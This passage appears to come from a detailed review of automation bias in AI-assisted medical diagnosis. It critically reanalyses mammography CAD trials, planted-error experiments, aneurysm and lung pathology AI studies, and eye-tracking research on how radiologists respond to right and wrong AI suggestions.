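In their 2004 paper, Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or may notice something doubtful, see that CAD has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case the reader is using a detection tool for diagnosis, which R2 had warned against.

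Researchers found direct evidence for the second by observing readers for about a month, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asking them to think aloud. Some gave the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. Others, when in doubt, took a mark as a reason to recall her. One reader said of a case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but would probably recall the woman because of the mark.

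The evidence that readers searched less when using CAD was weaker. Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had found no sign of this in the trial or in their experiments, though recall decisions reveal little about where a reader looked. However, an eye-tracking study found that people using CAD spent less time searching outside the marked areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

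Alberdi and colleagues later described a third possibility. A reader who knows that CAD marks will follow may provisionally clear a doubtful case, intending to reconsider if CAD marks it. If CAD misses the cancer, the reader never reconsiders, but would have recalled the woman if working alone. Telling readers to follow the instructions would not prevent this kind of miss, because this reader did follow them, looking at the films first and never dropping a suspicion over a missing mark.

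Taking reassurance from a missing mark can also be rational. In the trial, CAD placed at least one false mark on about 99 of the 120 healthy cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. A mammogram with no marks was unusual and more likely to come from a healthy woman. Readers who took this into account made 61 fewer false recalls among unmarked healthy women. Even in the set built for the experiments, 18 of the 27 unmarked cases were healthy.

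For this reason the group argued in *Computer Aided Detection* that telling readers to ignore missing marks could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it would lead to worse decisions. They doubted that readers could ignore a missing mark completely, and suggested teaching them how much weight to give it. The right weight depends on how often the software misses cancers and on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. In screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a missing mark would often usefully reassure readers and seldom mislead them. But when it did mislead them, the woman would suffer much more harm than from a needless recall.

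An extra miss is therefore automation bias only if the reader gave the missing mark too much weight, for instance by dismissing clear signs of cancer because CAD had not marked them. None of these studies measured how much weight readers gave to a missing mark or compared that weight with what it should have been.

### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

The trial's average could also conceal differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for them by giving every cancer a difficulty score and every reader a skill score, both from the readings without CAD:

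difficulty = share of readers who missed the cancer

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalled every woman would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The researchers then used statistical models to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD. The difference is the effect of CAD for that combination. They plotted these effects and saw a gain in one region and a loss in another. To check this against the actual decisions, they used the plot to choose cut-offs that separated the six most skilled readers from the other 44, and the 15 hardest cancers from the other 45.

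The 44 less skilled readers became slightly better at finding the 45 easier cancers, with a gain in sensitivity of 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers became worse at finding the 15 harder cancers, with a loss of 0.145, or 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Converting these changes into numbers of decisions shows how they disappear in the average:

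| Readers and cancers | Correct decisions without CAD | Approximate change with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | 1,776 of 1,977 | +32 |
| 6 most skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | 36 of 89 | −13 |
| The other two combinations | 441 of 928 | −2 |
| All | 2,253 of 2,994 | +17 |

A net gain of 17 in 2,994 decisions is about half a percentage point, which is why Taylor and colleagues saw no effect. The average loss per decision was about nine times the average gain, but the group of decisions that showed a gain was about 22 times as large as the group that showed a loss. If it had been only nine times as large, the gain and loss would have cancelled, so a clinic with a higher proportion of highly skilled readers or difficult cancers could lose detections with the same software.

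That conclusion depends on the loss being real, and the evidence for the loss is thin. It comes from six readers and 89 decisions, and the loss amounts to about 13 cancers. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing where the gains and losses were. Given enough ways to divide the data, anyone can find groups that seem to differ, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for that search. Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory and noted that Taylor and colleagues had found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently.

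Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The six readers were put in the top group because they did well without CAD, and some of them were probably lucky. Readers chosen that way tend to do worse on another reading, with or without software. They found 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, so a loss of 14.5 points would leave them at about 26%, close to the 29% that the other readers found without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was unlikely to matter much, because skill scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak grounds for ruling the effect out.

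The 2008 analysis of the paper forms deals with this objection better, because Alberdi and colleagues measured skill and difficulty across both readings, with and without CAD. They still found that the most skilled 10% to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on cancerous areas of moderate difficulty. This happened on areas that CAD had marked correctly, so misplaced trust in a missing mark cannot explain it. The researchers suggested that the marks distracted skilled readers, or that false marks were so common that a mark on a doubtful area made these readers less suspicious of it. The second explanation would be closer to distrust than to automation bias.

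Both analyses used the same 50 readers and the same trial, so neither can confirm the other. An independent test would measure readers' skill on one set of mammograms, fix the cut-offs in advance, and then have the same readers judge a new set with and without CAD. It would also need many more than six highly skilled readers.

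## Wrong suggestions in mammography, brain angiography and pathology

The marks in the British experiments left the diagnosis to the reader, but newer software often suggests an answer, such as a BI-RADS category (the standard scale for reporting breast images) or the name of a disease. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on what clinicians do when that answer is wrong, and the results vary widely. In one, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. In another, eight pathologists made more than 5,000 diagnoses with AI and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. Much of the variation comes from differences in how often the AI was wrong, which cases it was wrong about, and whether the researchers knew what the clinicians would have concluded alone.

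### Twelve wrong categories in 40 mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, from 1 for a normal mammogram to 5 for one that very probably shows cancer. The radiologists believed they were working with a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made up its suggestions. The program appeared to evaluate each image and then displayed a heatmap that the radiologist could switch off, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

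The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the results and each group's average experience. The figures for years in radiology are from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and those for experience with mammograms are from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

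| Group | Radiologists | Years in radiology | Experience with mammograms | Right category when AI was right | Right category when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists categorized two or three correctly on average, and the very experienced radiologists five or six. The group labels can be misleading, since even the "moderately experienced" had read mammograms for only about a year. Only five of the 27 radiologists had the experience a patient might expect of a breast radiologist.

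Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Dratsch and colleagues scored how much these suggestions biased each radiologist's ratings, and the average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, following such suggestions would tend to cause needless tests rather than missed cancers.

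The inexperienced group was also less confident in its own ratings than the other two groups. Its members rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at choosing categories at a median of two, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The AI had been right on 38 of the 50 mammograms.

Dratsch and colleagues worry in their paper that radiologists who come to trust an AI will "start mindlessly following" it (quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*). That description may be unfair to the beginners in this experiment. A doctor with five months of experience who has just seen a system get ten mammograms right in a row has decent grounds for deferring to it. The beginners overestimated the system's accuracy, but the researchers had arranged the first ten cases to encourage that.

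### The missing comparison with no AI

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group therefore compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and it combines two effects: the accuracy that right suggestions added and the accuracy that wrong suggestions took away. Suppose these radiologists would have chosen the right category 70% of the time on their own. Right suggestions then added about 10 points and wrong ones cost about 50. If they would have managed only 50%, right suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones cost 30. The data fit either story. (Both calculations also assume that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, which only unaided readings could have confirmed.)

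For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the radiologists did worse with this AI than they would have without it. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists would have chosen the right category for about 62% of the 40 mammograms. If they would have scored lower on their own, the AI improved their accuracy even though 30% of its suggestions were wrong. If they responded in the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would score about 77%.

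The percentages also count every wrong category as one error, though not every wrong category means a missed cancer. A radiologist who chooses category 2 (a benign finding) instead of 1 changes little for the woman, but one who chooses 2 instead of 4 (a suspicious finding) sends home someone who needed a biopsy. The scale also leaves some room for disagreement. Even when the AI suggested the right category, the very experienced radiologists chose a different one for almost a fifth of the mammograms. A radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring categories may reasonably follow the AI's suggestion.

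Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it does not show how much harm such advice would do in a screening clinic.

### False aneurysms from a real product

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in an artery of the brain, which can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries. The study used mdbrain, a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, and the scans came from a Munich practice that used it routinely. In ten scans, the program itself had wrongly marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a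 vessel or the funnel-shaped base of a small branch. The other ten had only correct marks.

Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers could therefore compare how the same person judged the same stretch of artery with and without the false mark. Like Dratsch and colleagues, they made over-reliance more likely. They first showed the radiologists five scans with correct marks, partly to build trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

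The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said whether the patient needed a follow-up examination. There were ten false marks and three radiologists in each group, which makes 30 readings per group:

| Group | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with AI | Follow-up advised, without AI | Follow-up advised, with AI |
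|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |

The false marks significantly affected only the residents, more than doubling the number of follow-up examinations they advised. Nearly all of these were further MRI scans. The neuroradiologists were just as certain with the marks as without them.

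The nine radiologists advised follow-up in 43 of 90 readings when they could see the software's false marks, but they had also advised it in 32 of 90 when they read the same cases without the software. Some of these vessels evidently look like aneurysms to people as well as to software. The false marks led to a net increase of 11 recommendations, all of it among the residents. Without the unaided readings for comparison, the study might have appeared to show that almost half of the false marks misled the radiologists.

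The software also helped the residents most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, or about 11 more detections across three readers and 12 aneurysms. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the software's benefit, because Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when it misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed that its makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they were not much concerned about misses.

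Some of the measured bias may also have been reasonable. A reader who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" still has the right answer, and a mark from a good program ought to make a reader a little less certain, by an amount that depends on how often the marks are right. In this experiment, half of the marked scans had an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues also consider a population in which 2% of people have one, and software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. For every 1,000 people scanned, that software would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and wrongly flag about 162 of the 980 without. Only about one flagged person in ten would have an aneurysm, so a mark would deserve much less trust in that population than in the experiment.

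Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding by the AI, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. If the finding was false, this would be an error of commission, but the software would not have changed the radiologist's mind about the image. Better judgement of when to trust the software would therefore not prevent the error.

### Written cases with a risk estimate

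*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used written descriptions instead of images. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Each case came with a percentage estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that differed by 33 to 80 percentage points.

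Twenty radiology residents each saw every case once and chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening. Residents were randomly assigned to see different versions of the cases. The same cases appeared with right and wrong estimates, so the wrong estimates could not have fallen on harder cases, as they could have in the mammogram experiment. Like that experiment, this one had no group without AI.

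The ten residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their right plans fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The ten residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, were about as accurate either way (90.7% and 89.3%).

Correct estimates may have helped the junior residents a good deal. With them, the residents chose the correct plan for 23 of the 25 cancers, yet they put only 11 of the 25 in a category that indicates cancer. Perhaps some of them saw the high percentage and recommended a biopsy without fully understanding why the case needed one. If so, part of the later fall came from losing help they would not have had without AI.

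Dusunceli Atman and colleagues emphasize a different result. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right category, they followed the AI to the wrong plan 19.4% of the time, or about 18 times in 93. The researchers conclude that trainees can classify a lesion independently but still defer to the AI when deciding what to do about it. As support, they report that the reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

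The 4.3% does not fit their other figures. Residents who saw wrong estimates chose the right plan 101 times. If 18 of the 93 right categories were paired with a wrong plan, at most 75 were paired with a right one, so at least 26 right plans were paired with a wrong category. The reverse pattern was therefore more common than the one the researchers emphasize. Residents also chose the wrong plan in 16% of the cases where the estimate was right, so some of the 18 were probably ordinary mistakes that happened to match the AI's. The 19.4% is therefore weak evidence that residents let the AI decide.

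The results on experience are harder to reconcile. Fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted the wrong estimates almost completely, whereas radiologists with 15 years of experience misread more than half of the mammograms for which the fake AI gave a wrong suggestion. The senior residents are unlikely to have been better readers, but they had an easier task, because the written case already listed the findings and they only had to compare these with the percentage. They also saw no run of correct answers that could have built their trust, and half of the estimates they saw were wrong. They seem to have noticed the errors, since their median confidence was one out of five in the wrong estimates and five out of five in the right ones. The junior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was three.

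All three studies suggest that experience protects clinicians to some degree, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the opposite when they analysed the British trial of CAD. The groups of highly experienced or highly skilled readers were very small in every case, with five radiologists in one study, three in another and six in the British analysis. The amount of protection probably depends on how easily the reader can check the suggestion.

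### Fifteen errors in a pathology trial

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue on glass slides or digital scans of the slides. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI called PulmoFoundation. The order of the two conditions was random, with four weeks between them. The four tasks included deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong suggestions the pathologists saw were the AI's own.

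The eight pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it, and all eight improved. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided diagnoses. These 120 came from 15 cases that all eight pathologists diagnosed. In 93 of the 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error.

On its own, that figure looks like severe automation bias. But Guo and colleagues also knew what each pathologist had concluded about the same case without the AI:

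| Diagnosis without AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Wrong | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Total | 26 | 94 | 120 |

(One of the 94 wrong diagnoses differed from the AI's, which leaves the 93 that matched it.)

In 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 went from right to wrong. Across the 120 diagnoses, the pathologists were right 34 times without the AI and 26 times with it, so the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, from an already very low 28% to 22%.

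Agreement is a particularly poor measure when there are only two possible answers, as in three of the four tasks. If the pathologist and the AI are both wrong about such a case, they must have given the same answer. The AI was wrong in 64 diagnoses on these three tasks. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 39 (61%) without seeing the AI's suggestion, and in 45 (70%) when they could see it. Researchers who recorded only the second figure would have blamed the AI for many mistakes that the pathologists made without it.

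The commission-error rate measures deference better because it counts only readers who were right at first. The pathologists were right without the AI in 34 of the 120 diagnoses and switched to a wrong answer in 12 of those, or 35%. That share is high enough to take the danger seriously, but it is a rough estimate from few cases. Some of the 12 changes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since the cases were hard and the pathologists changed four other diagnoses from wrong to right even though the AI's suggestion was wrong.

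The pathologists made far more errors by ignoring correct advice. The AI was right in 797 diagnoses that the pathologists had got wrong when working alone. They switched to the right answer in 473 of these and stayed wrong in the other 324. The AI alone was right 97.7% of the time, so accepting every suggestion would have raised the pathologists' aided score by six percentage points.

That comparison depends on the AI being very accurate on the cases it was given. The trial took place at the hospital where Guo and colleagues had also trained and tested the software, and it may be less accurate elsewhere. In a related task, telling primary from spread tumours in surgical specimens, its AUC was 0.989 at that hospital but 0.902 and 0.869 at two others. If the AI were wrong more often, clinicians who accepted its answers just as readily would make more errors.

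### How often the AI is wrong, and on which cases

The pathology figures make it possible to separate three things that determine how many right answers an AI's errors destroy:

share of right answers lost = share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those cases that clinicians get right alone × share of those right answers that they give up

In the pathology trial this is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2% of all diagnoses. Only the 35% describes how clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion. The 2.3% and the 28% depend on the software and the cases, and researchers choose both in an experiment with planted errors.

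Those choices can have a very large effect. The table below keeps the last share at 35% and varies the other two. The error rate is either the pathology trial's or the 30% that Dratsch and colleagues used. The errors fall either on cases like the 15 that PulmoFoundation got wrong or on cases like the ones it got right, which the pathologists working alone diagnosed correctly about 85% of the time.

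| Suggestions that are wrong | Cases on which they fall | Right answers lost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Hard (28% right alone) | 2 |
| 2.3% | Ordinary (85% right alone) | 7 |
| 30% | Hard | 30 |
| 30% | Ordinary | 89 |

The clinicians in the last row lose about 40 times as many right answers as those in the first, even though they are no more deferential. In practice the 35% would change too. Clinicians may well reject wrong suggestions more often when the case is easy, and they may learn to distrust an AI that is wrong a third of the time, unless the researchers first show them ten correct answers from it.

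Real errors tend to fall on hard cases. Guo and colleagues ranked the cases by how often the eight pathologists had been right without AI, and 13 of PulmoFoundation's 15 errors fell in the hardest third. There were none in the easiest third. Clinicians therefore have fewer right answers to lose to a real AI's errors than to errors planted at random, though they are also less able to spot them. All 15 errors came from the third of cases in which the AI itself was least certain, but the pathologists could not see its level of certainty. (Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether showing it would help.)

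Selection remains a problem even with a real product, because researchers still choose which of its errors to include. Kim and colleagues included as many false marks as correct ones. They also found their scans by searching the text of radiology reports, which probably favours false marks that the original radiologist had noticed and described. False marks that fooled that radiologist would have appeared in the report as aneurysms, so the search may have missed the most misleading ones.

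*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) comes closer to showing how much clinicians change their minds in an ordinary mix of cases, without special selection for errors. Ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations alone and then again with a real AI's output. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings, more often up than down. Of the breasts that experts judged suspicious, the residents recognized 72.0% alone and 82.3% with the AI. They agreed with the experts about the other breasts as often as before. Because the standard was expert opinion rather than biopsy, the result does not show that the residents found more cancers.

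An overall gain like this can hide harm on the few cases where the AI was wrong, and the small loss in the pathology trial may not be typical of real errors. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, British screening readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39% when they read with the AI.

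## Eye-tracking studies of mammogram readers

A reader can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless. The British researchers suspected that a missing CAD mark might lead to either mistake, but they had not recorded where readers looked. Researchers have since tracked readers' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. In the two main studies, from Nottingham in England and Nijmegen in the Netherlands, readers moved their eyes differently when they had AI. The Nottingham readers also missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed than they did without AI, while the Nijmegen readers were more accurate overall with it.

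### What an eye-tracker records

The Nijmegen researchers placed a small device in front of the screen that lit the radiologist's eyes with two infrared lights and recorded the reflections with a camera. They used the reflections to calculate where on the screen the radiologist was looking, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). The eyes take in detail mainly when they pause, and Gommers (2026) calls these pauses fixations in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. Researchers can count and time fixations, and measure how soon and for how long a reader looks at a lesion. They can also calculate coverage, the share of the breast that lies close to at least one fixation.

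Asking readers where they looked would be much less reliable than tracking their eyes. In an experiment described in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people looked at a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where their eyes had paused, and did no better than when they guessed.

An eye-tracker shows where a reader's eyes pointed, which is not quite what the reader noticed. A reader can look at a tumour without recognizing it, or notice a large, bright lump in peripheral vision. The share of the breast counted as covered also depends on how much the researchers assume a person can see around each fixation. The Nijmegen researchers assumed a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees, or about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. By that measure, the radiologists in their study covered only about a tenth of the breast, but they did not necessarily ignore the rest.

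Gaze data can help to explain a missed cancer. Researchers call it a search error if the reader never looked at the lesion, a recognition error if the reader looked only briefly, and a decision error if the reader looked long enough to have noticed it and then dismissed it. They separate recognition errors from decision errors by a cut-off in viewing time, so the distinction involves some guesswork about what the reader was thinking.

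### The Nottingham study

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI made by Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked every region that scored at least 10.

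The AI had got nearly half of the cases wrong. Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI had found 26 of these cancers and missed 14. It had falsely marked 14 of the 20 women without cancer and left the other six unmarked.

Among the 14 women whose cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the median reader recalled ten of them alone and five or six with AI. Among the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the median reader wrongly recalled 11 alone and eight or nine with AI. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers seemed to trust the AI when it marked nothing but to resist it when it marked too much.

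Readers' eye movements changed slightly with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. In one group of cases, the average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports this change for the false alarms, whereas AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. The abstract is probably right, because the journal paper, as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, links the finding to "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks.

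The difference matters because shorter looks at missed cancers would suggest that readers had examined them less carefully. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, drew that conclusion in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* He wrote that readers "dwelled for less time on the very cases that contained cancer" and that the gaze data explained the mechanism.

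Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But these were different mammograms, and the heavily marked ones may have taken longer because they had more to examine.

### Deference to the AI or fewer recalls in general

Both main results could also have come from readers recalling fewer women, both with and without cancer. Gommers describes signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions. In this model, each mammogram gives the reader an impression of how likely cancer is, and the reader recalls the woman if that impression exceeds some threshold. A reader who raises the threshold, even while ignoring the AI, recalls fewer healthy women, which raises specificity, and fewer women with cancer, which lowers sensitivity.

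All ten readers worked without AI first, so anything that made them more reluctant to recall women in the second round would look like an effect of the AI. For instance, they may have decided that they had recalled too many women in the first round. Readers' habits do change without AI. Gommers cites studies in which readers recalled fewer women as they worked through a batch of mammograms, though the number of cancers they found mostly held steady. Researchers can address this problem by having half of the readers start with AI.

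The false alarms give a rough estimate of how much a general shift might explain. The median reader's odds of recalling one of those healthy women fell by 58%, from 11:3 to 8.5:5.5. If the odds of recalling a woman with a missed cancer had fallen by the same proportion, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 51%. The general shift would then account for 20 of the 32 points, and the missing marks for the other 12. The general shift may have been larger, because the false marks could have partly hidden it by pushing readers towards recalling those healthy women.

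The AI itself could also have reduced the readers' false alarms. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram from the study with three AI marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did with AI. The researchers counted these marks as a false alarm by the AI, yet a reader could easily take a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 as reassurance. In that case, some of the readers who appeared to resist the AI were following it. Results broken down by score would help settle this.

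The other cases in the set offer a better test, because deference and a higher threshold should affect them differently:

| Cases | If readers follow the AI's marks | If readers recall fewer women in general |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marked | More recalls | Fewer recalls |
| Cancers the AI missed | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls |
| Healthy women with false marks | More recalls | Fewer recalls |
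| Healthy women with no marks | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls |

Readers recalled fewer healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, which fits the right-hand column better, unless low scores reassured the readers. The 26 cancers that the AI marked would be the most useful evidence, but the abstract gives no sensitivity for them. If sensitivity rose on those cancers while it fell on the ones the AI missed, a general shift could not be the whole explanation.

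A small study of chest X-rays shows what both patterns look like in individual readers. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a lump in the lung. The radiologists first read them with boxes around possible lumps, which they believed came from an AI, and then without boxes at least two weeks later. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of X-rays on which each radiologist reported a lump, first without the boxes and then with them:

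| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a correctly boxed lump | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| 24 with a lump but no correct box | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| 12 healthy, with a false box | 0 → 1 | 5 → 10 | 0 → 2 |
| 48 healthy, with no box | 3 → 13 | 17 → 1 | 2 → 6 |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes in every row, and found only two of the 24 lumps that lacked a correct one. This radiologist's overall sensitivity hardly changed (79% without boxes and 81% with them), so the problem would not have shown in the total. In every row, Radiologists 1 and 3 reported more lumps in the session with boxes, even on X-rays that had no box, which following the boxes cannot explain. The boxes may have made these two radiologists more suspicious in general, or the radiologists may have become less inclined to report anything by the second session, which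 was the one without boxes. The Nottingham readers also recalled fewer women in their second session. Two radiologists are far too few to establish a rule, but their results make session order a serious concern.

### How much the eye movements explain

The changes in gaze in the Nottingham study were small compared with the fall in sensitivity. A drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 13 fixations in half a minute instead of 14. The median reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers, and one fewer fixation per mammogram does not obviously explain that.

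An average over the whole mammogram could hide a larger change at the tumour, if the missing fixation would have landed there. To find out, researchers would need to check whether readers had looked at each cancer they missed. If most had looked at it for some time, the AI probably affected their judgement rather than their search.

The change in readers' decisions could also have caused the change in their eye movements. A reader who suspects a lesion looks at it again, compares it with the other view of the breast and marks it. Readers who found fewer lesions suspicious would do less of this.

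The lower fixation rate (p = 0.03) could also be due to chance. Two gaze measures across four kinds of case make eight comparisons. If the AI affected none of them and the eight were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would still be about one in five. The shorter fixations (p = 0.001) are harder to attribute to chance, but they probably occurred on mammograms of healthy women with false marks, which the readers judged more accurately with AI.

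Taib and colleagues have one good argument that the changes were more than a general drift. Hall reports that readers' fixations changed only when the AI was wrong, whereas readers who were bored or hurried in the second round should have looked differently at every kind of case. The six healthy women without marks were too few to test this properly, but the 26 marked cancers give the argument some support. The argument is weaker against the possibility that readers raised their threshold for recalling women, which might hardly affect how they look at an obvious cancer.

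Pesapane's claim that the gaze data explained the mechanism is therefore too strong. The study gives good evidence that experienced readers found fewer of these cancers in the round with AI, but weak evidence that this was because they searched less.

### The Nijmegen study

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen studied a more favourable set of cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI called Transpara. Half of the women had cancer. The radiologists came from ten institutions and had a median of 12 years of experience.

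The AI placed each examination in a risk category, such as low or very high, and the radiologist could click a button to show marks and scores on particular regions.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | +0.04 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | +5.5 points | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | +2.1 points | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | +1.4 s | 0.33 |
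| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | −1.6 points | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | +1.0 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | +0.4 s | 0.13 |

The radiologists recalled women with cancer 785 times out of 900 with AI and 735 times without it, and made 19 fewer false recalls with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the increase in AUC was, so they were better at telling diseased from healthy cases when they used AI. A change in recall threshold alone cannot raise the AUC, because it only moves a reader along the same ROC curve.

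With AI, the radiologists' reading time stayed about the same, but they spent an extra second on the lesion and covered about a seventh less of the breast. The researchers acknowledge in the paper, quoted in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI. They think the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the suspicious regions after switching on the AI marks. That would explain why the marks did not lead them to the lesion any sooner. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade report on the study, adds that radiologists covered more of the breast before switching on the marks than afterwards.

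The risk category also seems to have affected how closely the radiologists looked. They spent less time on examinations the AI rated low risk and more on those it rated medium-high. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* shows one radiologist's fixations on the mammogram of a healthy 72-year-old whom the AI had rated low risk. Coverage was 12.3% without AI and 9.2% with it. Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured radiologists, much as the absence of a CAD mark had reassured some British readers.

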